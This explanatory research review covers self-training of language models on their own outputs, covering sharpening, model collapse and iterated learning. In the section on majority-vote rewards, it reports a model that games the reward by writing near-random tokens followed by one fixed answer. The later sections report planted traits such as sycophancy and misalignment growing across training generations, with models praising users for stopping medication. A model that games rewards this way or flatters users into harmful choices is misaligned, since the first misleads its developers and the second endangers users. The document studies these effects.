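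|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 98.8 | 98.0 | Between 32 and 64 attempts |
| AMC | 83 | 98.8 | 97.6 | Between 256 and 512 |
| OlympiadBench | 673 | 85.6 | 83.2 | Between 256 and 512 |
| Minerva | 272 | 77.6 | 75.7 | Between 128 and 256 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 76.7 | 86.7 | Not by 1,024 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 53.3 | 70.0 | Not by 1,024 |
| Average | | 81.8 | 85.2 | |

The self-trained model's higher average comes entirely from the two AIME sets, where it solves three more problems from 2024 and five more from 2025. The starting model leads on the four larger benchmarks, where it solves 26 more problems in total. That puts it 18 ahead overall, but the average gives every benchmark the same weight.

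The AIME results are also a weak test of ability when a model gets 1,024 attempts per problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems. Models don't guess uniformly, but a correct answer among that many attempts can still come from a flawed solution.

In the same comparison, the model trained by GRPO, which learned from an answer key, beat the starting model on all six benchmarks at 1,024 attempts. GRPO therefore did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve here, whereas self-training seems to have narrowed it slightly on the larger benchmarks.

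Even that loss may be reversible. If self-training had only multiplied the logits by a constant, raising the trained model's temperature would restore the starting model's exact probabilities, and therefore its pass@1024. A crossover at one fixed temperature shows that the trained model's answers vary less, but the missing solutions might come back at a higher temperature.

### Changes that no temperature can produce

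Li and colleagues tested whether training had only the effect of lowering the starting model's sampling temperature, which would leave the most likely token unchanged at every position. They gave the starting and trained models the same 240 unfinished solutions and compared their scores for the next token. In seven cases, the most likely token had changed by a clear margin, which a change in temperature cannot cause. At that rate, the most likely token would change at about 20 positions in a 700-token answer.

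The single temperature at which the starting model came closest to the trained one was about 0.91 (equivalent to multiplying its logits by 1.104), a surprisingly small change. The trained model in this test solved 65% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, while the starting model solved only 50% at a temperature of 0.3, its best setting. A slightly lower temperature therefore can't explain the trained model's lead, because even a much lower one doesn't close the gap.

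These results do not show that the seven changed tokens caused the improvement, and Li and colleagues do not claim that they did. The test rules out a change of temperature, but not sharpening towards the most likely complete responses. That kind of sharpening can change the most likely next token, for instance when a slightly less likely token leads to one very likely ending.

In a different experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the improvement lies in the text that the trained model writes. They froze a self-trained generator and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on its responses. For comparison, they trained another copy on responses from the untrained generator, using the same questions and temperature schedule. On MATH-500, the first student scored 64.9% and the second 40.7%. The first came within 0.1 points of the self-trained generator's own score without inheriting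 any of its parameters. With eight attempts per problem, the students scored 86.4% and 85.2%, so the better text mainly made the student more reliable on problems that either student could sometimes solve.

Lowering the untrained generator's temperature improved its text as training data, but not nearly as much as self-training did. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with both generators at a temperature of 0.3. The student trained on the untrained generator's text scored 50.2%, the same as the untrained model at that temperature, as expected if the student fit its training text exactly. The student trained on the self-trained generator's text scored 67.1%.

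### Better beginnings

To find out which part of a solution had improved, Li and colleagues had one model begin a solution and another finish it. They took up to the first 128 tokens of each solution, stopping before any final answer, and had each model complete this opening four times. Both models wrote their openings at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of correct answers on 120 MATH-500 problems.

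| Who wrote the opening | Starting model finishes at 1 | Starting model finishes at 0.3 | Self-trained model finishes at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| Self-trained model | 58.1% | 72.5% | 70.2% |

The openings account for most of the improvement. The unchanged starting model rose from 34.2% to 58.1% when it was given an opening from the trained model. With the opening fixed, the starting model at temperature 0.3 did about as well as the trained model at temperature 1, so the effect of training after the opening looks like a change of temperature.

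The trained model's openings are harder to reproduce by lowering the sampling temperature. Li and colleagues had the starting model write new openings at a temperature of 0.3 and kept the 107 problems for which these were long enough to use. They cut the trained model's openings to the same length and had the starting model finish every answer at 0.3. It answered 68.5% of the problems correctly from the trained model's openings, 55.4% from its own new openings, and 57.8% with no opening.

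Almost all of this difference comes from a few problems. Before Li and colleagues matched the lengths, the lead was 13.8 points, and 19 of the 107 problems accounted for 12.4 of those points. On those 19, the colder openings stopped early, in 18 cases because the starting model was already about to give its final answer. The starting model got 17% right from these openings and 87% right from the trained model's openings. On the other 88 problems, the trained model's openings led by only 1.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

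Shortening the trained model's openings to match the starting model's barely lowered the score, so extra length was not the reason. A more likely explanation is that the trained model keeps working on problems that the starting model, sampled at a lower temperature, answers too early. This change is useful but narrower than finding better methods in general. Some of the openings could also have given away the answer. When Li and colleagues removed the 14 problems in which the correct answer appeared in an opening, the trained openings still led by 24 points in the original comparison at a temperature of 1.

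### How fitting one question changes another

A trained model can do better than its starting model at any temperature because all of its answers depend on the same parameters. Li and colleagues show this with a model that has only two parameters, a and b. It chooses between two actions, and its probability of choosing action 1 on question x is

$$p(1\mid x) = \sigma(ax+b), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

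The model starts with a = 1 and b = 0. It trains on a single question, x = 1, using its own samples at a temperature of 0.5. On this question, it chooses action 1 with a probability of σ(1), or 73%, at a temperature of 1, and σ(2), or 88%, at 0.5. To match the samples, training has to raise a + b from 1 to 2.

Many pairs of values would do this. One is a = 2 and b = 0, which would make the model the same as the starting model at a temperature of 0.5 on every question. Gradient descent ends at a different pair, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, because both parameters affect the output equally at x = 1 and so rise by the same amount.

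The two solutions agree at x = 1 but differ elsewhere. At x = −0.1, the starting model chooses action 1 with probability 47.5%. Lowering the temperature reduces this probability, and raising the temperature can bring it close to 50% but never above. The trained model has a logit of 1.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 = 0.35, so it chooses action 1 with probability 58.7%. If action 1 is correct, the trained model is more likely to be right than the starting model at any temperature, although it never trained on this question and nobody told it which action was right.

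If action 0 is correct, the same training lowers the chance of success from 52.5% to 41.3%. Because the model uses shared parameters, training on one question can improve its performance on another beyond that of the starting model, but whether it does depends on how the two questions are related. Self-training on mathematics problems may help with other mathematics problems because similar habits, such as finishing a calculation before answering, work on many of them.

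Li and colleagues also trained a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its own answers to about 12,300 questions on science, logic and general knowledge, then tested it on unfamiliar questions that require combining facts from several passages. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 11.7 to 14.4 (95% interval for the gain 1.6 to 4.1). A change of temperature can't explain this gain, because the test always used the most likely token. But the test allowed only 32 tokens per answer and the scores were low, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer more directly.

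### What "latent" can mean

In the weakest sense, every ability is latent in every language model. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so any model could in principle write any correct solution. To be informative, a claim that an ability is latent must include how to elicit it from the starting model, such as the number of attempts, the temperature or the rule for choosing among samples.

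By that standard, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had the ability to solve nearly all of MATH-500, given 1,024 attempts on each problem and someone who could recognise the right answer. The best self-trained version solved 78% on a single attempt, which the original model did not match at any temperature that Li and colleagues tried. Power sampling might get closer, because it favours responses that are likely as a whole. Comparing it with self-training on the same model and problems would show how much of the remaining gap this kind of sharpening can close.

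In the two-parameter example, the starting model leans towards action 0 at x = −0.1 at every temperature, but the trained model leans towards action 1. "Latent" therefore can't mean that the starting model already had the right answer and only had to become more confident in it. One could still call the reversal latent in the starting parameters and the training procedure, since they fully determine it, but the word would then cover anything that training produces, including reversals that make the model worse.

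## What happens when the loop repeats

The basic loop updates the generator after every round, so each new batch of answers comes from a model already changed by earlier batches. Most of the gain in mathematics depends on this repeated updating, but on code it eventually left the model worse than it was at the start.

### Two effects of a new generator

Updating the generator changes both which partial solutions it reaches and which tokens it writes next from a given partial solution. Suppose the starting model sets up an equation in 40 of 100 answers to a question and follows it with the right step 70% of the time, so 28 answers in the training data contain both. If the updated model sets up the equation in 50 of 100 answers and follows it with the right step 80% of the time, 40 answers contain both. Of the 12 extra answers, 8 come from reaching the equation more often (10 more times, at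 80%) and 4 from continuing correctly more often once there (40 times, at 10 percentage points more).

Li and colleagues split the change in the student's average training direction in the same way:

$$g_1 - g_0 = \sum_\zeta \big(d_1(\zeta)-d_0(\zeta)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{b_1}[s] \;+\; \sum_\zeta d_0(\zeta)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{b_1}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{b_0}[s]\big)$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new generators. As before, d(ζ) is how often a generator reaches context ζ, and b is its distribution over next tokens there. The symbol s is the gradient of the student's log probability for the sampled token. The formula doesn't require the new tokens to be better. If the step after the equation were a common mistake, the same feedback would put more copies of that mistake into the next batch.

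### Freezing the generator

To measure how much the updates matter, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions, in the same order and with the same temperature schedule. One copy went through the normal loop, while the other trained on fresh answers from the unchanged starting model. In another run, they froze the loop's model after 300 rounds, used it as the generator and kept training a student from that point. The table gives pass@1 on MATH-500.

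| Rounds | Generator updated every round | Generator frozen at the start | Generator frozen after 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 65.0% | 41.2% | – |
| 650 | 67.4% | 35.6% | 66.0% |
| 900 | 67.1% | 31.7% | 66.2% |

The temperature schedule is a simpler explanation for the middle column than damage from long training. The sampling temperature starts at 0.6 and reaches 1 after about 630 rounds. A student that copied the frozen starting model exactly would behave like that model at a temperature of about 0.8 after 300 rounds, and at 1 near the end. At a temperature of 1, the starting model solves 30.4% of MATH-500. The student finished at 31.7%, so it had apparently gone back to behaving like the starting model. Li and colleagues are more cautious, and point out that their theory does not establish that the student's parameters return to their old values.

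So the 35-point gap at round 900 overstates the benefit of refreshing the data. The student that learned from the starting model at a fixed temperature of 0.3 scored 50.2% after 300 rounds, about 15 points behind the loop.

The loop keeps its gains when the temperature gap closes because its generator changes along with the student, so nothing pulls the student back towards the starting model. Accumulated cooling can explain little of the gains that remain, because the trained model most closely matched the starting model at a temperature of 0.91, which is only slight cooling.

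Freezing the generator after 300 rounds made little difference to test scores. On newly sampled test answers, the run with continued updates scored 67.8% at both later checks, against 66.0% and 66.2% for the run with the frozen generator. The interval for the first difference is 0.1 to 3.6 points, and the interval for the second includes zero. By round 300 the model had answered 38,400 of the roughly 40,300 training questions once each, so most of the improvement came before it had seen any question twice.

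A less demanding alternative is to skip refreshing and have the starting model write all the answers in advance. Li and colleagues' version averaged 45.5 across the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the loop. The gap was largest on first attempts (21.0% against 39.5%) and shrank to 7.5 points with eight attempts and 2.7 with 32. But this run also used a learning rate a hundred times higher and trained on the same answers three times, so the difference can't all be attributed to refreshing. A fixed dataset can still work, since the Apple group's large gains on code came from one, though their recipe got its signal partly from truncation, which the mathematics runs did not use.

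### Coding runs that went on too long

Two of Li and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct got worse at coding with more training, one using low-temperature sampling and the other using high-temperature sampling. The coding score is the average of pass@1 and pass@5 on two sets of programming problems, and the untrained model scores 53.7 at a temperature of 1.

The cold run's highest score, 54.9, came after only two optimiser updates, the first of which had a learning rate of zero. By round 64 the score had fallen to about 49.5. The model had also become far more certain of its next token by the end of the run. Its entropy on a fixed set of texts written by the starting model fell from 0.21 to 0.07 nats per token. But it predicted those texts less well, and its average loss on them rose from 0.37 to 0.69 nats per token.

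After a small early gain, the hot run's pass@1 fell much further, from 51.0% at round 16 to 19.2% at round 64. Its sampling temperature started at 1.2 and was still 1.1 when the run stopped. A rough calculation suggests that repeated training at these temperatures raised the model's effective temperature too far. If each round covered a tenth of the distance to an exact fit, the model would behave like the starting model at a temperature of about 1.3 after 16 rounds and about 2.5 after 64. The best temperature for the untrained model was 1.2, so 1.3 would be close to ideal and 2.5 far too high. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and Li and colleagues leave the cause of the decline open.

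Both coding runs stopped halfway through a temperature schedule meant for 128 rounds, so the gap between sampling and training never closed. In the mathematics runs it did close, and the score levelled off. The coding runs also had a peak learning rate ten times higher than the mathematics runs. A coding run that finished its schedule would be the obvious first step in finding out which of these two differences mattered.

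Nothing in the training showed that the coding runs had gone wrong. The loss measures how well the student predicts its own latest answers, which become easier to predict as the student grows more certain. Li and colleagues noticed the decline because they ran tests with known results.

### Rewarding agreement

Training on an intrinsic reward can cause a failure that plain imitation does not directly cause. A majority-vote reward, for example, pushes the model towards its most common answer even when sampling and training temperatures are equal.

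He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where that push leads. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If p is the probability of the majority answer, fully optimising one round's reward changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right one 35%, and various others the remaining 25%. With β = 1, the wrong answer rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, while the right one falls to 4%. Had the right answer started with the extra five points, it would have won in the same way. Real training takes only a partial step each round, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer still approaches certainty, provided that it stays in the majority and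 that every step raises its probability.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) followed this process in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 questions and received a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the majority. On two of the three training sets, this did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Meanwhile the reward jumped, because the model had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question, so its answers matched the majority.

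When the reward is for matching the majority vote, a model that always answers 7 gets full reward on every question. Plain imitation's objective has no such shortcut, because a model that fits it exactly writes what the generator would write for each question at some other temperature. Imitation's failures on code had a different cause, since it used no vote.

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model against stored majority answers from the starting model, accuracy stayed stable and about as high as with updated votes, whereas freezing the starting model as the generator in the imitation runs lost most of the gain. Shafayat and colleagues froze only the labels. The model in training still wrote the answers, and the stored labels determined which ones were rewarded, so the model could move well beyond the text that the starting model usually writes.

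### What predicts the decline

He et al. tested five intrinsic rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also using DAPO. All five helped at first, but nearly every setting ended in decline. With the most stable settings they could find, the decline came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the questions.

The way a model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty (which compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution) got worse more slowly.

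The researchers attribute the timing mainly to how well the model's initial confidence tracks correctness. They trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using an entropy reward, and checked whether its most likely answer changed. In 22 cases the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. So on any single problem, training mostly reinforces the answer the model already favors, and average accuracy improves only if correct answers tend to start out more likely than wrong ones.

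Harder questions should therefore make the decline start sooner, which fits Shafayat and colleagues' results. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up for three passes through the data and reached about the level of training with true answers on the whole set. They could pick the easy questions without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities.

The number of training questions also affects whether a model collapses. He et al. ran 600 steps on subsets of different sizes, and training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. Their explanation is that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few questions without changing much else, whereas a large set keeps supplying new questions until a general habit of agreeing with itself raises its reward. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 questions had moved about twice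 as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. Training on 32 questions improved scores on other problems even when the questions were chosen so that nearly all of the majority votes were wrong. Because training on the small sets stayed stable, the paper's description of collapse as inevitable is too strong, at least for runs of this length.

He et al. use the decline to test how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They train the model on majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Among seven models, those that took longer to reach that step also gained more from later training with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training on all of them. They say the test needs no labelled answers, but they define an accurate reward as one that matches the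 reward from the true answer, so the test as described does need them. Without labels, a user would have to watch for side effects such as shrinking answers or a sudden jump in agreement.

### How rare answers disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as the degradation that occurs when each generation of models learns from data the previous one produced. In early collapse the model loses rare kinds of output. In late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variety.

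Random sampling alone can eliminate rare answers, even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose a model takes an unusual approach in 1% of its answers to a question. It writes 100 answers, the next model learns the exact proportions among them and writes 100 of its own, and so on. The chance that the first 100 contain no unusual answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the approach a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. The chance that the approach has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and about 84% after ten.

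In this process, the share of unusual answers, averaged across lineages, never changes. The unusual approach becomes more common in a few lineages, and if the process continues forever, it has a 1% chance of replacing everything else and a 99% chance of vanishing. Self-training at equal temperatures is similar, in that the model drifts even though the expected update is zero. If a proportion reaches zero during this drift, it stays there.

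Sampling at a lower temperature makes the loss much faster. If the choice between the unusual approach and the common one depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the unusual approach's share from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance that it appears in none of 100 answers rises from 37% to 95%. Truncation can remove the unusual approach in one step.

Real language models forget less completely than this, because softmax leaves every token some probability and what a model learns from other questions can preserve an approach. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and then trained later generations on text from earlier ones. When the training data included no original text, later generations predicted real articles less well than the first, though still better than the model before any fine-tuning. The generated text shifted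 towards passages that were likely under the first model, but it also included more passages that the first model would almost never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, predictions got only slightly worse.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite sampling, because the models generated text by beam search. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for a likely one, which made unusual text less likely to appear from the start.

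Part of this loss is useful in training a model to solve mathematics problems. Most of what a model rarely writes is wrong, and self-training improves pass@1 partly by making such outputs even rarer. But it also makes the model less likely to solve problems that require an unusual approach. That may be why the self-trained model solved slightly fewer problems than its starting model on the larger benchmarks when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem.

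### Keeping the original data

Most early studies of collapse threw away the old data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When new stories replaced the old ones, the models' loss on held-out original stories rose from one generation to the next, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell.

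The "real" data in this experiment came from TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. This suggests the protection comes from retaining a fixed set of text produced outside the loop, whether or not a person wrote it.

Accumulating also means training on more data, so the group ran a version that replaced the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the accumulated set. The models still got worse, but more slowly. The group's mathematical analysis, for linear regression, ranks the three methods in the same order. If the error from fitting one original dataset is one unit, replacement adds another unit every generation. With ever-larger synthetic sets, generation i adds 1/i, so the total grows slowly but without limit. With accumulation, it adds 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the three totals are 10, 2.9 and 1.55.

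Accumulation did not fully protect image models trained on faces. Their error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded error as avoiding collapse, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, ten natural datasets would reduce the error to about 0.1 units, compared with 1.55 units for one natural dataset and nine generated ones. By that standard, accumulation keeps the error bounded but wastes most of the added data.

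The two definitions help reconcile results that seem to conflict, because a model can stop improving as its dataset grows without getting worse. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this literature, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, and a rebuttal on the grounds that many of the catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training.

The most recent work examines how much outside data is enough to prevent collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) mixes fresh real samples into every round of training. When the fresh share was only 10%, errors built up and the generated data spread out, away from the true distribution, so collapse does not always mean narrowing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too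 little fresh data, and it counts repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model as a case of the same loop. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) is more hopeful. It derives a criterion separating collapse from stability when data accumulate and the training procedure cannot distinguish real samples from generated ones. However, the result concerns estimating the mean and spread of a bell curve, which is very different from training a language model.

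The basic loop is risky by these standards because it replaces its data every round and never trains on an outside answer. It relies instead on a short run, a small learning rate and, in the mathematics runs, a temperature gap that closes. Mixing in some original text would be a natural safeguard for longer runs, but it would also pull the model back towards habits that self-training had changed.

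### Generated text on the web

A slower version of the loop runs without anyone planning it. People publish text that models wrote, developers collect text from the web, and later models train on it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* calls the machine-written part of scraped web data "a significant fraction" but gives no figure. Any figure would depend on how well detectors recognise generated text and on whether to count pages that a person drafted and a model polished.

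Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that the web resembles their experiment in which data accumulated more than the one in which new data replaced old. Old pages mostly remain available, and training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. Under that assumption, a runaway decline is unlikely. The continued availability of old pages is less reassuring about knowledge that only new human writing can supply, such as recent events or changes in how people speak. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction to become more valuable for this reason.

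People also choose what to publish. Someone who asks a model for five versions of a paragraph and posts the best one has filtered the data, which the basic loop never does. This filtering could help if readers and writers reward accuracy, but it could just as easily favour text that is merely fluent or flattering.

Published text can carry the temperature signal that drives deliberate self-training. For example, the recommended settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct are a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, while pretraining normally computes its loss at a temperature of 1. A model trained on enough text sampled at these settings would learn to favour the tokens that the earlier model already favoured, even though its developers never intended to train it on another model's answers.

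## Whether traits and values grow stronger

Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of its answers to questions about their plans. A developer trains it on its own answers and asks the questions again. If the next version flatters 40% of the time and the one after that 50%, the trait is growing stronger. The rate could also stay near 30% or fall. A single rise is weak evidence of a trend, because a batch of training answers can contain extra flattery by chance, and the next version will copy it.

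When a program samples and trains at the same temperature, the expected update is zero, so a model that keeps training on its own answers does not, on average, become more flattering. But if each version starts from the same initial model, that model's habits influence the result every time. Cognitive scientists worked out how such chains behave long before anyone trained language models this way.

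### Chains of learners

In iterated learning, each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces the utterances for the next one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that learners follow Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here h is a hypothesis about the language and d is the data the learner sees. The prior, P(h), is the probability of h before the learner sees any data. Griffiths and Kalish suggest treating it as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting h. For a fine-tuned model, the closest equivalent to the prior is the initial model's habits together with whatever the training method learns most easily.

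Their example has two languages, but the same numbers can describe flattery. Suppose every model is either flattering or frank, and its successor infers which from one of its answers. In half of the cases the user's plan is good and both kinds of model praise it, so the answer doesn't help the successor tell them apart. In the other half the plan is bad, and a flattering model praises it 95% of the time, while a frank model criticises it 95% of the time. The prior probability that a model is flattering is 60%.

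Praise for a good plan leaves the probability of the flattering hypothesis at 60%. Praise for a bad plan raises it to 97%, and criticism of a bad plan lowers it to 7%. A learner that samples from its beliefs becomes flattering with these probabilities, while one that picks the most likely hypothesis always becomes flattering unless it saw criticism of a bad plan. The table shows the share of flattering models in many such chains.

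| Generation | Sampling, all start frank | Sampling, 60% start flattering | Picking the likeliest, all start frank | Picking the likeliest, 60% start flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 36% | 60% | 53% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 76% | 88% |
| 3 | 56% | 60% | 87% | 92% |
| Long run | 60% | 60% | 95% | 95% |

Learners that sample a hypothesis converge to the prior wherever they start. If the prior is 60% flattering and 60 of every 100 models are flattering, about 14 flattering models have frank successors in each generation and about 14 frank models have flattering ones, so the share stays at 60%. Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis exaggerate the prior, because they become flattering whenever an answer is uninformative. Only 2.5% of flattering models have a frank successor, while more than half of frank models have a flattering one. The strength of the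 prior barely matters here, since the chain would still end at 95% flattering if the prior were 51% instead of 60%.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that samplers converge to the prior for any set of hypotheses, as long as learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other. More data per generation makes each copy more faithful, which slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. Even samplers can therefore lose a trait. If a developer adds flattery to a model whose prior disfavors it, in theory the flattery should fade.

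Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They proved that learners who share a prior and always pick the most likely hypothesis end up certain of one that the prior favours, unless a filter rules it out. They also call amplification inevitable for any model that keeps learning from its own samples. That claim is too strong, because learners who sample a hypothesis, rather than pick the most likely one, only return to the prior. Even the learners in the flattery example who pick the most likely hypothesis stop at 95%, because noisy answers keep making some of them frank.

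Most of Ren and colleagues' experiments put the previous generation's output in the prompt, without any training. In one, a model received 20 acronyms and invented 20 more, which were passed to the next generation. Models tend to favour common words, and when 10 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose to 96%. When the program passed on only the uncommon ones, that share ended at 50%.

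It is unclear which kind of learner a fine-tuned language model resembles. Training produces one set of parameters, and Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be read as a search for the most likely hypothesis. But those parameters can represent a mixture, such as flattering 60% of the time, and sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the mixture. Sampling at a lower temperature favours the more common behaviour, which is closer to picking the most likely hypothesis. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats fine-tuning as iterated learning and argues that passing on 50,000 passages per generation slows the growth of a model's biases but doesn't stop it. Those biases are linguistic, such as a preference for frequent or simple forms, so the paper offers little evidence about flattery.

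### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues tested traits directly, using chains of models in which each model trained on the previous one's output. They used a small set of examples to plant one of seven traits in the first model of each chain. The traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), pessimism about the chip maker NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, for which the examples were reckless financial advice.

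GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on two scales from 1 to 100, one for the strength of the trait and one for coherence. A run counted as amplification if its trait score in any cycle from the fourth on was at least 15 points above that of the first trait-bearing model. This test is fairly generous because one high score is enough.

In the plain imitation runs, where the models answered requests for everyday advice, most traits held steady or faded. The exceptions depended on tiny details. The lucky trait grew when Roe and colleagues planted it with 24 examples and trained each later version on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in another set of runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

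This pattern looks more like sampling luck than a systematic effect, since a thousand answers represent the previous version much better than thirty do. In iterated learning theory, larger samples should also preserve a trait for longer.

Roe and colleagues then replaced the chat answers with free-form documents to imitate how generated text gets into pretraining data. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. Misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grew with 30 documents per cycle and held steady or faded with 50.

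Where a trait did grow, the text usually got worse. The lucky model reached nearly the maximum score by writing mostly strings of lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies or echoed the question. Anyone reading these outputs would notice the problem. Sycophancy was an exception, because the amplified models stayed fluent while they praised users for maxing out their credit cards or stopping their medication. Their answers became formulaic, but a user who sees one answer at a time could easily miss it.

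### Rerunning the exceptions

Roe and colleagues used new random seeds to rerun some of the settings, most of which had produced amplification. In half of the reruns, they kept the original model with the trait and changed the seeds only for the later sampling and training. In the other half, they also replanted the trait from scratch.

| Trait | Amplified, same trait-bearing model | Amplified, trait planted again |
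|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, parameters carried over | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

All five sycophancy cases came from one setting, where 5 of 10 reruns reproduced the effect. Hopelessness grew in most reruns, so this was not a fluke, at least for those starting models.

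The right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks, because planting a trait with few examples is unreliable. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 planting examples raised the trait score from about 5 to about 40. A model planted again with the same number of examples therefore often ended up without the trait, which left nothing to amplify. We can learn little from those reruns about what happens to a trait once a model has it. The left-hand column is better evidence on that question, but it probably overstates how often amplification happens in general, since Roe and colleagues chose most of these settings because a trait had already grown there once.

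Two side experiments carried the parameters forward from cycle to cycle, as the basic loop does, instead of restarting from the initial model. In one, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 reruns, similar to the 20 before. In the other, Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained repeatedly on its own documents, and no trait grew significantly. So carrying parameters forward does not seem enough to amplify a trait under imitation, though two experiments are limited evidence.

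### Preference training that favours the newest model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) was the one method that amplified traits reliably. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the cycle. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to that copy.

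Usually people or another model choose the better answer, but Roe and colleagues used no judge. They always took the chosen answer from the latest version and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest version. Each cycle continued training from the previous version's parameters.

It is possible to work out which way this pushes a trait. Suppose a single logit decides whether an answer shows it. At the start of a cycle π equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the average first step changes that logit in proportion to

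$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(q^+ - q^-)$$

where $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the shares of chosen and rejected answers that show the trait. The push is upward whenever the latest version shows the trait more often than the initial model. Plain self-imitation at equal temperatures has no such push, because it has no rejected answers to move away from.

A rough calculation shows why restarting matters. Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 10% of its answers and the model with the planted trait shows it in 30%. Assume, arbitrarily, that one training cycle raises the logit of the trait's frequency by five times the gap between the shares of chosen and rejected answers that show the trait.

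| Cycle | Parameters carried over | Restart each cycle | Restart, training twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 18% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 14% | 99% |

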